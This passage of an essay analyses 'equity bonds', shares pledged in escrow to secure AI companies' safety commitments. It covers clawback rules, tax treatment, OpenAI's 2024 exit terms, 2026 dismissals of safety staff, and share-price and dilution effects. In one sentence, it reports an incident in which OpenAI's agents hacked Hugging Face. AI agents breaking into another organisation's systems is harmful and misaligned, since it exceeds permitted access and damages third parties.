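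Suppose the share price then halves. The shares are now worth $3 million and total pay is $7 million. The holiday is worth $420,000, but the project would add only $300,000 to the value of the shares. To restore the incentive, the account uses $1.2 million of its cash to buy more shares, which brings the holding to $4.2 million. The chief executive's total pay stays at $7 million, so the company isn't rewarding them for the fall. If the price rises, the account can sell shares, but the proceeds stay inside it in case the price falls again.

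Keeping some cash in the account would improve an equity bond slightly. In the earlier case with a 20% gain and a 10% chance of forfeiture, a $1 billion pledge entirely in shares was worth $1.08 billion on average after a breach. If half of it were cash, the average would be $990 million, so the founder would lose $10 million on the pledge, far too little to cancel the gain on their other shares. A bond also shouldn't copy the rule of buying shares after a fall, since that would swap cash, its safest asset, for shares that might fall further.

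The gradual release is more useful, especially for employees who leave. Returning shares in stages weakens the deterrent for a pledger who is still employed. But someone who has left can't commit a new breach, and old breaches become less likely to surface over time. If the account released a fifth of the remaining balance each year after departure, about half of the original balance would remain after three years.

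An incentive account can't replace a bond, however, because it penalizes bad decisions only through the share price. The price may never fall if the harm is to people outside the company, or if nobody traces the harm to the model, so the account needs a separate safety trigger.

### Recovering money already paid

Edmans and colleagues describe clawbacks as a cure and gradual release as prevention. A clawback also requires the board to decide to pursue a current or former colleague, whereas gradual release is automatic. American regulators have tried to reduce the board's discretion, but only for errors in a company's accounts.

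Rule 10D-1, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2022, applies when a listed company has to restate its accounts because of a material error. The company must recover any incentive pay from the previous three financial years that its top executives wouldn't have received under the correct figures. If a chief executive received $5 million for hitting a revenue target and the corrected revenue would have earned only $3 million, the company must recover $2 million, even if the chief executive did nothing wrong.

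The rule applies to Anthropic now that its shares trade on Nasdaq, but a falsified safety test wouldn't trigger it unless the accounts were also wrong. It covers only top executives and only pay that depends on financial results or the share price. The tester in the example isn't a top executive, and their shares vest based only on time.

A safety clawback could still borrow some of the rule's terms. Under the rule, the company has very few grounds for excusing an executive, and it can't reimburse the executive or pay for insurance against the loss. Recovery regardless of fault would be harsh on a tester who made an honest mistake. It seems more reasonable for a chief executive, who can make sure that no model leaves the company untested.

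### Replacement grants, hedges and loans

A company can defeat a forfeiture by giving the person new shares and passing them off as ordinary pay. To prevent this, the contract could require any pay above the previous year's level to go to the beneficiary for up to three years, stopping once the total matched the amount forfeited. This would sometimes penalise a real promotion, but it avoids having to prove what the company intended.

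Companies often compensate recruits for unvested shares they lose by changing jobs, and a rival AI developer might do this for a talented researcher who had cut corners. British bank regulators dealt with this problem in 2017 by requiring the new employer to reduce such awards if the old one later finds that the banker misbehaved. No such rule covers AI companies, so a bond would have to rely on shares that were already in escrow.

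Hedging is a limited threat to the bond. A founder can buy a put option, which pays out if the share price falls below a set level, but the option doesn't replace shares forfeited for breaking the promise. A founder who has agreed to sell the shares later at a fixed price has less to gain from a breach, because the buyer gets any increase in their value.

A bond fails if forfeiture itself triggers a payment to the founder. A prediction-market bet that the company will break its promise would do this, so the contract should ban such bets along with the insurance and loans discussed earlier. Even ordinary hedges undermine an incentive account, because it works only if the executive remains exposed to the share price. American listed companies must disclose whether they let employees hedge company stock, but they may allow it.

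### Tax on shares the holder has lost

Taking back an employee's shares can leave them with a tax bill on shares they no longer own. Section 83 of the US tax code treats shares received for work as income once the recipient can transfer them or no longer runs a "substantial risk" of losing them. Under Treasury regulations, the risk of losing shares for committing a crime or being fired for cause doesn't count as substantial. Losing them for falsifying a safety test looks very similar, so the employee would probably owe tax when the shares vested, even if the shares then had to spend three years in escrow.

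Suppose the tester has to repay everything they received from the 2,400 vested shares, and the contract, like Rule 10D-1, makes no deduction for the tax they paid. The tester owes $240,000 but kept only $144,000 after tax. They have to pay the other $96,000 from their savings or recover it from the government.

Section 1341 sometimes lets people reduce their current tax bill by the tax they paid in an earlier year on money that appeared to be theirs, if it later turned out that they had no unrestricted right to it. But the tester may really have owned the shares, subject to a condition that they later broke, and the tax authorities have resisted giving relief in such cases. An ordinary deduction may not help either, because Congress suspended the one employees would normally use, starting in 2018, and abolished it in 2025.

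Wrongdoing makes relief still less likely. Joseph Nacchio, the former chief executive of the telephone company Qwest, paid about $18 million in tax on profits from insider trading and later had to forfeit the profits, about $44.6 million. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused him relief under section 1341. His forfeiture arose from a criminal case, and a court might be more generous to an employee who lost shares under a private contract, but the employee couldn't count on it.

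One solution is for the company to promise to deliver the shares three years after they vest. The employee would then generally owe income tax only on delivery, and none on shares they never received. But this tax delay usually depends on the shares remaining within reach of the company's creditors. An independent escrow is meant to put the shares beyond the company's control, which could make the tax due immediately. To preserve the delay, the company would have to keep the shares and give the beneficiary a right to demand them after a breach, which is less secure than escrow.

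Founders mostly avoid the problem because they usually receive their shares when the company is worth almost nothing, and section 83(b) lets them choose to pay any tax on unvested shares at that point. A founder who did this and later forfeits shares worth $1 billion has paid little or no tax on them.

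## How OpenAI used departing employees' equity, and what followed in 2024

When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling very powerful AI, resigned in May 2024, former employees said almost nothing in public. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) attributed this silence to an agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. It forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

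This worked the same way as an equity bond, but it secured a promise of silence. A safety researcher who left OpenAI and warned the public about the company could lose shares that often made up most of their pay.

### What the documents allowed

Kelsey Piper's second report, which Vox published on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. OpenAI was then worth about $80 billion. Its papers gave it three powers over the vested equity, or "units", of people who left:

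- Departing employees lost their vested units unless they signed a release within 60 days. The release gave up legal claims against OpenAI and included the promise not to criticise it.
- If OpenAI dismissed someone, it could cut their vested holding to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion".
- OpenAI could decide who took part in its tender offers, which were practically the only way to sell.

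In practice people had much less than 60 days. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to study them, a representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within the seven. Another employee asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing could affect their equity, and that "we're just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

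The employees also got nothing new for signing. The agreement described their reward as keeping the equity they had already earned.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the provision dated from 2019. Some of the broadest powers were in the founding documents that Sam Altman signed on 10 April 2023 for the holding company that handled employees' equity.

### Most people signed, but Daniel Kokotajlo refused

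Most former employees gave in, according to Vox, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused. He left OpenAI around April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AI generally smarter than humans). He estimated that the equity he was giving up was probably about 85% of his family's net worth. Refusing preserved his right to criticise OpenAI, but a confidentiality agreement from when he joined still barred him from revealing its secrets.

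Kokotajlo seems to have kept the equity as well. Piper originally reported that he had had to surrender it, but on 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. His 60 days had probably not run out by then. The introduction to an April 2025 interview with him, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, also describes him as "risking millions in equity", not as having lost it. His refusal was no less costly at the time, because he expected to lose the money.

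Another former employee declined to sign and consulted a lawyer. In new papers, OpenAI dropped the claim that it could cancel his units and instead warned that he would not be eligible for future tender offers unless he signed.

### Altman's apology and the release of former staff

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. When she asked whether this was a change of policy, as her sources thought, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

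Altman apologised on 18 May, the day after the first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and that the exit papers should never have mentioned cancelling it. He added that he "did not know this was happening" and should have known.

The leaked papers make it harder to believe that Altman didn't know about the clauses. Kwon had signed a letter stating the 60-day condition in plain language, and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. All three signatures on the signature page of the holding company's papers were Altman's. OpenAI gave no direct answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have got there without his knowledge. The signatures don't prove that Altman was lying, since a chief executive may well sign long documents without reading every clause. Kwon's account is also damaging, because he said that the team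 had noticed the problem about a month earlier, yet OpenAI announced no change until Piper had published.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that Altman and other executives took questions about the exit terms at a staff meeting on 22 May. The next day, OpenAI confirmed that it was removing the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and releasing most former employees from it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the release excluded agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee.

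### The fight over who could sell

OpenAI told Vox in May that former employees had historically been eligible to sell their equity at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change. But it hadn't promised never to exclude anyone from a tender offer. In CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024), published on 11 June, a former employee described asking whether OpenAI would exclude anyone from a sale or force anyone to sell, and getting no reply.

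OpenAI had held three tender offers since 2021. Former employees typically sold months after current ones, and in at least two rounds they could sell only $2 million of units each, while current employees could sell $10 million. At one round a year, someone who left with $10 million of units would need five years to sell what a current employee could sell in one round. OpenAI could also exclude anyone it decided was not complying with its policies.

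People who had joined a competitor couldn't take part in the tender offers and had to sell directly to OpenAI or to investors it approved. OpenAI explained that the law required it to give all sellers in an offer the same information, which had included unannounced details of its deals with Microsoft. That is a reasonable ground for excluding competitors' staff, but it doesn't explain why someone who had left to teach or retire could sell only a fifth as much as a current employee.

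CNBC also found a clause that let OpenAI buy back a former employee's units at any time for their "fair market value". Employees had told the tax authorities that their units were worth $0 when they received them, and some feared that OpenAI could take them back for nothing. OpenAI said it had never required a repurchase at $0. Even at a fair price, someone who had to sell $1 million of units in June 2024 would have missed a gain of about $9.7 million, ignoring dilution, because OpenAI's valuation rose from about $80 billion to $852 billion by August 2026.

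OpenAI changed the rules within two weeks of that report. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reports that current and former employees would have the same sales limit, that people working for competitors could join the tender offers, and that OpenAI would not force buybacks at fair market value. Current staff would still come first if employees wanted to sell more than investors wanted to buy. For example, if investors wanted $1 billion of shares and current staff offered $900 million, former staff offering $300 million might sell only $100 million.

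The new rules applied to a tender offer that December. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, might be able to sell any OpenAI shares they still owned. OpenAI later also let former employees donate their equity to charity, according to Field's *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change*.

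### What former employees did next

In June 2024 Kokotajlo helped organise an open letter in which current and former AI company employees asked for more freedom to raise concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found their specific allegations thin. Kokotajlo's only concrete complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signatories may have given little detail because other confidentiality agreements still bound them, even after the threat to their equity had ended.

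The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that whistleblowers had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They alleged that employees had to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and waive their right to government whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures. The allegation matters for a safety bond because regulators, like arbitrators, depend on insiders for evidence.

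In April 2025, twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo, filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from non-profit control. One of them, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood "to lose a lot of money" if Musk won.

Markov's position shows that owning shares discourages criticism even when no contract mentions it, because criticism that damages the company also lowers the value of the critic's own shares. This deterrent is much weaker than the old exit terms. A former employee with $5 million of shares would lose $50,000 if their criticism lowered the company's value by 1%. Under the exit terms, they could have lost the whole $5 million.

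### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's power to cancel a dismissed employee's equity might have mattered again in the autumn of 2026, when the company fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the research organisation OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

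OpenAI and the employees it fired disagree about the reason. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of employees breaking its rules on handling information, and that it did not link the dismissals to METR or the hack. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, and that "Talking to METR was my job." Wang says she was told she was fired for opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her access to it for recruiting, and that she had asked for that access to be removed. In a joint letter, the three wrote that the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak up.

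The public dispute has been about confidentiality and trust, and there are no public reports that OpenAI threatened the three researchers' vested shares. OpenAI's 2024 promise never to take away vested equity wasn't limited to people who resigned, so it should cover these researchers.

A company can still put a lot of financial pressure on staff without touching vested shares. Someone who receives $1.5 million of stock a year, OpenAI's average in 2025, and loses their job with two years of a grant left to vest forfeits $3 million. Losing that much is enough to make an engineer careful about what they tell an auditor. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that whistleblower law probably wouldn't help an engineer who had shared information only with a private organisation.

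Since an equity bond relies on outside auditors, the contract should protect the employees who deal with them. For instance, the company could agree that if it dismisses one of these employees during an audit, their shares keep vesting until an arbitrator has reviewed the dismissal. Some people who deserved to be fired would vest shares for a few extra months, but that seems worth accepting so that employees can answer auditors honestly.

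### How the exit terms differ from a safety bond

OpenAI's exit terms made people's shares depend on their conduct, as a well-designed safety bond would, but the two differ in nearly every other respect.

| | OpenAI's exit terms before May 2024 | A safety bond |
|---|---|---|
| Whose shares are at risk | Anyone who leaves | Founders and executives who decide on releases |
| Who controls the shares | OpenAI | An independent escrow agent |
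| What triggers the loss | Refusing to sign, criticising OpenAI, or OpenAI's own decision | Breaking a published safety commitment |
| Who decides | OpenAI | Arbitrators |
| Who gains from a forfeiture | OpenAI's other owners | An outside beneficiary |
| Whom the promise protects | OpenAI | The public |
| Who knows the terms | People who must keep them secret | Everyone |

These differences answer the complaint that a safety bond would simply repeat what OpenAI did. They also mean that some of what worked for OpenAI would not work for a bond.

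### Why an unused threat was enough

If OpenAI is right that it never cancelled vested equity, it got most departing employees to sign without carrying out the threat. That is encouraging for a safety bond, which ideally would also work without taking anyone's shares.

The number of signatures probably overstates the effect of the equity. Many people who leave a company have no wish to criticise it and would have signed without equity at stake. The seven-day deadline and the shortage of legal advice also put pressure on people to sign.

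Criticism is also much easier to deter than an unsafe release. A former employee who criticises OpenAI makes no money from it, so *g*, the proportional gain in the company's value, is zero at best. All their vested equity was at stake, so *f* is 1. The earlier condition for deterrence, *pf* ≥ (*g* + *k*)/(1 + *g*), then becomes *p* ≥ *k*, where *p* is the chance of forfeiture and *k* is what speaking freely is worth to the person as a proportion of their holding. A 10% chance of forfeiture would therefore silence anyone who valued speaking freely at less than a tenth of their equity. The same chance would deter a founder who had pledged a tenth of their shares only from breaches that raised the company's value by less than about 1%.

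The threat was even stronger for people who had most of their wealth in OpenAI. Suppose, as before, that each halving of a person's wealth hurts them equally. For someone with 85% of their wealth in vested units, a 10% chance of losing the units is as bad as a certain loss of about 17% of their wealth, twice the average loss of 8.5%.

But the threat did not work on everyone. Kokotajlo expected to lose all his equity and still refused, so he must have valued speaking freely at least as much as the equity. It is encouraging that someone would do this for the sake of safety, but it also suggests that a bond might not deter a founder who is just as determined to release a model.

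Secrecy probably helped keep the threat credible. Former employees couldn't openly compare experiences, so they had no easy way to learn that OpenAI had not cancelled anyone's units. A safety bond, by contrast, would have to be public to reassure anyone. If a company broke its promise and its founder kept the shares, everyone would know, and the bond would deter very little from then on. The first clear breach would therefore have to lead to forfeiture.

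### Blocking a sale instead of cancelling shares

Vox argued that excluding people from every tender offer made their equity conditional on signing, even though OpenAI could truthfully say it had cancelled nothing. This is right for someone who needs the money soon, because a former employee with a mortgage and $2 million of units they can't sell is not much better off than one with no units.

But blocking sales is the weaker of the two threats, and there is little evidence that it worked just as well. Vox described one person who received that threat, and he had already resisted the first. OpenAI also told CNBC that it had offered all eligible former employees the chance to sell at the same price, whatever they had signed. A person who can't sell still owns the shares, and may be able to sell them if the company goes public. Someone barred from selling in 2024 would have kept units that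 were worth more than ten times as much by August 2026. They might have ended up richer than colleagues who sold, though they couldn't have known that at the time and would have borne the full risk of a collapse in value.

A safety bond could use a temporary ban on selling as a milder penalty than forfeiture. If an auditor reported a minor breach, such as publishing test results two weeks late, the escrow agent might hold the founder's shares for an extra two years instead of giving them away. A mistaken decision would do less damage because the founder would get the shares back. The penalty would be weak against a founder who didn't need to sell, and at a listed company it would work only on shares already in escrow.

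### Keeping the lever away from the company

OpenAI's exit terms applied to everyone who left, and Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over buying back their equity. It would therefore be unfair to assume that OpenAI designed the terms to silence safety researchers. But whatever OpenAI intended, the promise not to criticise the company burdened only those who wanted to criticise it.

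This lesson applies to a safety bond. If the bond let an AI company cancel the shares of any employee who "endangers safety", the company could use that right against an engineer who told outsiders about a dangerous model, on the grounds that the leak helped attackers. Precise triggers, an independent judge and an escrow agent would prevent this, but only for the pledged shares. A founder who had pledged 10% of their holding would still have the other 90% under whatever terms the company had written. The contract should therefore also stop the company from cancelling or freezing a pledger's other shares in retaliation for reporting a breach or giving evidence about one.

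### What publicity did and did not fix

OpenAI dropped its threat to cancel equity just six days after Piper's first report. But the provision had existed for about five years by then, and the secrecy clause had helped hide it. OpenAI kept its restrictions on selling equity for about another month and lifted them only after further reporting.

OpenAI's employees also had an unusually strong reason to be angry, because the terms threatened their own savings. One who had recently resigned tagged Altman on the company's internal chat and asked how he expected people to trust him with artificial general intelligence when he had failed at the "much more basic task" of not threatening departing staff. Because employees were so upset, OpenAI risked losing people it badly needed.

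Publicity might do much less to enforce a safety bond. If a founder released an untested model and then fought to keep the pledged shares, most employees would lose nothing, and some would have gained from the release. OpenAI's staff last forced a reversal in November 2023, to bring back their chief executive. A bond therefore needs a contract that can be enforced without public outrage.

The scandal also made it harder to introduce a bond that puts safety conditions on shares employees already own. Altman wrote in his apology that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and OpenAI has since promised never to take any away. Imposing such a condition now would break that promise and give staff good reason to suspect the company's motive. A founder who chose to pledge their own shares would avoid both problems.

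## What pledged shares are worth when they are needed

A founder who pledges $1 billion of shares hands over a fixed number of shares, which may be worth much more or much less when a breach occurs. Anthropic's first two weeks on the stock market give an idea of how fast that value can change.

### Anthropic's first weeks of trading

At the listing price of $83, $1 billion buys about 12.05 million Anthropic shares. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November 2026 and closed their third day at $87.64, according to Canelakes. They closed the fourth day at $81.91 (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). They fell as low as $73.85 the next day and closed at $121.04 on 3 December (新浪科技, *Anthropic上演大反转*, 2026). The next morning they hit a record $124.17, then fell to $114.44 by 9:47 (每日经济新闻, *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%*, 2026).

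| Moment | Share price | Value of 12.05 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| Listing price, 18 November | $83.00 | $1.00 billion |
| Opening, 19 November | $111.50 | $1.34 billion |
| Close, 23 November | $87.64 | $1.06 billion |
| Low, 25 November | $73.85 | $0.89 billion |
| Close, 3 December | $121.04 | $1.46 billion |
| Record, 4 December | $124.17 | $1.50 billion |
| 9:47 the same morning | $114.44 | $1.38 billion |

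No known breach of a safety promise caused these price swings. 新浪科技 attributes them partly to the small number of shares the public can trade. News about other companies also affects the price. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) describes Anthropic as a proxy for the whole AI sector. On 4 December, AI shares fell together after a report that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets, according to Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). The shares an Anthropic founder pledged could therefore lose value because of a competitor's poor results.

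These price swings matter less than they seem to for a founder who cares only about money, because the deterrence condition depends on the fraction of shares pledged. A founder who pledged 5% of their holding at $83 still has 5% at stake at $124. The swings do matter when the temptation is worth a fixed sum. For example, a founder might be willing to pay $500 million to be first with a new model and face even odds of forfeiture. Ignoring any effect of the release on the share price, the expected loss from forfeiture would have been $445 million at the November low and $748 million at the December record, so the bond would have deterred this founder only at the December price.

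The beneficiary also has to sell the shares. Investors traded about 2.3 billion Anthropic shares in the first ten sessions, so 12 million shares would be about a twentieth of an average day's trading. But if the seven founders forfeited all their shares, the beneficiary would have about 1.7 billion to sell, more than Anthropic sold in its public offering. Selling that many quickly would push the price down, while a slower sale would expose the beneficiary to further price swings.

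### Shares without a market price

A private company's shares get a price only when someone buys a large block of them. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion that September and $380 billion in February 2026, before the listing at about $1.5 trillion. They valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, $500 billion in October and $852 billion in March 2026.

The official value does not change between deals such as funding rounds and buybacks, whatever happens to the business. OpenAI's buyback in August 2026 used the same $852 billion valuation as the funding round in March. OpenAI's shares had no public price that could fall after the December report on its revenue, but shares in SoftBank, an early investor in the company, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss within a day, Newsday reports.

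American companies that grant stock options hire appraisers to value their shares, usually at least once a year and again after any major event. An appraiser typically starts from the last funding round or the prices of similar listed companies, then applies a discount because the shares are hard to sell. The result depends heavily on the starting point. Amazon invested in Anthropic in April 2026 at less than half the valuation that other investors were offering, so a pledge worth $1 billion at Amazon's price would have been worth about $2.3 billion at theirs. Any contract that depends on the value of private shares therefore has to specify which price applies.

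Headline valuations also price all shares equally, even though investors in private companies usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back first if the company is sold cheaply. Suppose investors pay $50 billion for a tenth of a company, valuing it at $500 billion. If a buyer later pays only $60 billion for the whole company, those investors take $50 billion, and the founders and employees share the other $10 billion. A founder's pledge of $1 billion in ordinary shares would then be worth about $22 million, a fall of 98%, compared with 88% for the company as a whole. Preferred shares normally convert into ordinary ones when a company goes public, so this is mainly a problem for bonds at private companies.

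### When the breach itself cuts the price

The discovery of a breach could cut the share price just as the founder forfeits the shares. For example, a founder with $3 billion of shares might pledge a third of them. If an accident then reveals that the company skipped its tests, and the price falls 60%, the founder's holding drops to $1.2 billion. Forfeiture takes a further $400 million, leaving $800 million. The founder has lost about 73% of the original value, but forfeiture accounts for only 13 percentage points of that, compared with 33 if the price had not moved.

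This makes the bond an unreliable source of compensation. A victims' fund counting on $1 billion gets $400 million, and it is likely to get even less after a worse accident.

Deterrence suffers much less, because the fall in price is itself a punishment. Suppose a breach would raise the share price by 20% if nobody found out, but there is an even chance of discovery, which would leave the price 60% below where it started. The founder's shares would then be worth on average 80% of their earlier value, so a founder who understood those odds would keep the promise even without a bond.

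If discovery would leave the price only 10% below its starting point, the average is 105%, and the breach is tempting again. Pledging about 11% of the shares would be enough to remove the temptation. The founder had to pledge a third when the price kept its 20% gain even after discovery, so a fall in the price reduces the pledge needed, but it can't make up for weak detection. With only a 10% chance of discovery, even a fall to 60% below the starting point leaves the average at 112%, and pledging every share would reduce that only to 108%.

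A bond is therefore most useful against breaches that investors wouldn't punish. An untested release that sells well and hurts nobody may leave the share price higher than before. Many shareholders wouldn't react to a skipped test. Index funds buy whatever is in their index, and BNN Bloomberg cites an estimate that by the end of the year they could buy up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨 盘中创上市新高* (2026). When investors do react, every shareholder loses money, including employees who argued against the release.

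### When the company issues new shares

AI companies issue new shares to raise money for computing power and to pay employees. Each issue reduces the percentage of the company that existing holders own, which is called dilution. If the number of shares grows by a quarter, a 5% stake becomes 4%.

Issuing new shares reduces a founder's percentage of the company, but it need not reduce the value of the founder's stake. Suppose a company worth $400 billion has 1 billion shares at $400 each, and a founder owns 50 million of them, a 5% stake worth $20 billion. The company sells 250 million new shares at $400 and receives $100 billion in cash. It is now worth $500 billion, and the founder's stake has fallen to 4% but is still worth $20 billion.

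The founder loses if the company sells the new shares for less than they are worth. At $200 each, the company would raise only $50 billion. It would then be worth $450 billion, or $360 a share, and the founder's stake would fall to $18 billion. If the company got nothing of value for the new shares, the stake would fall to $16 billion. The founder also loses if the company sells shares at a fair price and then wastes the money.

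Anthropic's listing was close to the fair-price case. The company had about 16.9 billion shares in June 2026, including those that options and similar rights could create, and the offering added 1.127 billion. Ignoring other changes, a founder's 240 million shares fell from 1.42% of the company to 1.33%, and Anthropic received $93.5 billion. The buyers paid $83 a share, and the price ended the first day at $97.17. Their gain of about $16 billion came at the expense of the earlier shareholders, who were about 1% worse off than if the buyers had paid $97.17. But five days later the price was below $83, and the buyers appeared to have paid slightly too much.

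A contract should state the pledge as a number of shares, because "0.1% of the company" can mean different things. *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (The Korea Times, 2026) gives two values for Anthropic on its second day of trading: $1.2 trillion for the existing shares and about $1.6 trillion on a fully diluted basis. On those figures, 0.1% of the company was worth either $1.2 billion or about $1.6 billion.

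Dilution hardly affects deterrence, since it reduces a founder's pledged and unpledged stakes in the same proportion. New grants to the founder are a bigger problem. If a founder has pledged a tenth of 50 million shares and then receives another 50 million outside the escrow, the pledged fraction falls to a twentieth. The contract could require the founder to place a tenth of any new grant in escrow.

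It could also protect the beneficiary by making the company add shares to the escrow whenever it sells new ones below the market price. In the half-price example, the escrow would need about 11% more shares to keep its value, at the other shareholders' expense. Companies mostly sell shares cheaply when they are in trouble, and a rescuing investor might offer less or withdraw if part of the value went to the escrow. It would be reasonable to limit this protection to cheap sales to insiders, who are most likely to abuse them.

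### Gambling after a crash

Investors once valued Character.AI, an AI companion service, at more than $1 billion. The company faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used its service, and it announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In early December it announced that a buyer had won the auction for its platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. That is about 3% of $1 billion, and shareholders may receive none of it because creditors are paid first.

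A pledge that has lost 97% of its value is a very weak restraint. A founder who pledged $1 billion of shares would then have $30 million at risk, which may matter a great deal to someone with no other money but very little to someone who sold other shares before the crash.

A failing company also has a stronger motive to take risks. Suppose an AI company would sell for $20 billion but owes its lenders $19 billion. Its shares are worth $1 billion, and a founder with 2% has $20 million. Releasing a model untested has a 10% chance of making the business worth $100 billion and a 90% chance of making it worthless. On average, the release halves the value of the business. But the shareholders keep everything above $19 billion if the release succeeds and lose only $1 billion if it fails, so it raises the average value of the founder's stake from $20 million to $162 million.

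Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Even if forfeiture were certain, a founder who had pledged a tenth of the shares would still have $146 million on average after the release. Removing the temptation would take a pledge of 88%. Long-term computing contracts like Anthropic's act much like debt, because the company owes the money however badly its models sell.

### Haircuts

Lenders who accept shares as security count only part of their market value in case the price falls, a discount called a haircut. With a haircut of *h*, a founder securing $1 billion must pledge shares worth $1 billion/(1 − *h*). A 50% haircut requires $2 billion of shares, or about 24.1 million Anthropic shares at $83. They would still be worth $1 billion if the price halved.

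Haircuts of this size are normal for shares. American brokers can generally lend an investor no more than half the purchase price of listed shares. In 2023, Tesla's policy was stricter and limited Elon Musk's loans to a quarter of the value of the Tesla shares he pledged. At that 75% haircut, a founder would have to pledge $4 billion of shares to secure $1 billion.

The contract has to settle how many of the shares a breach would cost. If the founder loses all 24.1 million, the haircut has simply doubled the pledge. The alternative is to fix the penalty at $1 billion, transfer as many shares as it takes to reach that amount and return the rest:

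| Share price at forfeiture | Shares forfeited | Shares returned | Value to the beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| $124.17 | 8.05 million | 16.05 million | $1 billion |
| $83.00 | 12.05 million | 12.05 million | $1 billion |
| $41.50 | 24.1 million | None | $1 billion |
| $33.20, a 60% fall | 24.1 million | None | $800 million |

For pledged shares to still be worth $1 billion after a 60% fall, the founder would have to pledge $2.5 billion of them, a 60% haircut. Covering a fall like Character.AI's would require more than $30 billion, but an Anthropic founder's whole stake was worth only about $20 billion at the listing price. Haircuts can therefore protect the beneficiary from a bad year but not from the company's collapse. Larger haircuts also leave the founder with more shares they can't sell, give away or borrow against while the pledge lasts.

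### Fixing the penalty in dollars

A fixed dollar amount gives the beneficiary a predictable sum, but the penalty no longer grows with what the founder stands to gain. If an untested release turned a founder's $20 billion holding into $100 billion, a $1 billion penalty would fall from 5% of the holding to 1%. Inflation would also reduce the penalty's real value. American consumers expected prices to rise 3.5% over the following year, according to a December 2026 survey cited by Newsday. If prices rose at that rate for five years, $1 billion would buy about 16% less.

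The parties could avoid both problems by making the founder forfeit either 12.05 million shares or $1 billion worth of shares, whichever is worth more. The founder would lose $1.5 billion at a share price of $124.17 and $1 billion at $41.50. This version is the hardest to get anyone to sign, because the founder would lose more after a rise in the price and get no benefit from a fall.

The number of shares needed to make up a dollar amount also depends on when they are priced. On the morning of 4 December, $1 billion was 8.05 million Anthropic shares at the record price and 8.74 million by 9:47. Timing can affect much larger sums. A report that Canelakes cites implies that Anthropic's board can add the next 2% of the company to its Public Benefit Fund once the shares reach about $124.50. The record on 4 December was 33 cents short of that, and 2% of the company at that price is about $45 billion.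 Using an average price over 30 trading days would make a bond much less sensitive to a single morning. At a private company, an appraiser would have to set the price, and the founder and the beneficiary would have strong reasons to dispute it. Setting the bond as a fixed number of shares would avoid that dispute.

### Topping up the pledge

The founder could promise to add shares whenever the pledged shares were worth less than $1 billion, instead of pledging extra shares at the start. This would have required about 160,000 more shares at the close on 24 November, and would require 18 million more after a 60% fall.

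Top-ups let a founder pledge fewer shares while the price is high, but they work only if the founder has enough unpledged shares left when the price is low. A founder who has sold or donated the rest can't add any, and one who has borrowed against them may have to meet a bank's demands at the same time.

The contract also needs a penalty for failing to top up. If the founder loses the whole pledge, a stock market crash can cost them $1 billion even though the company has kept every promise. Without any penalty, though, the founder can ignore the duty. A milder penalty would be to keep the existing shares in escrow for longer. Checking the value once a quarter would also help, because the shares that an Anthropic founder added on 24 November would have been unnecessary by 3 December. The escrow agent shouldn't release shares when the price rises, because a breach that raised the price would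 then free part of the pledge.

### Moving into cash and government bonds

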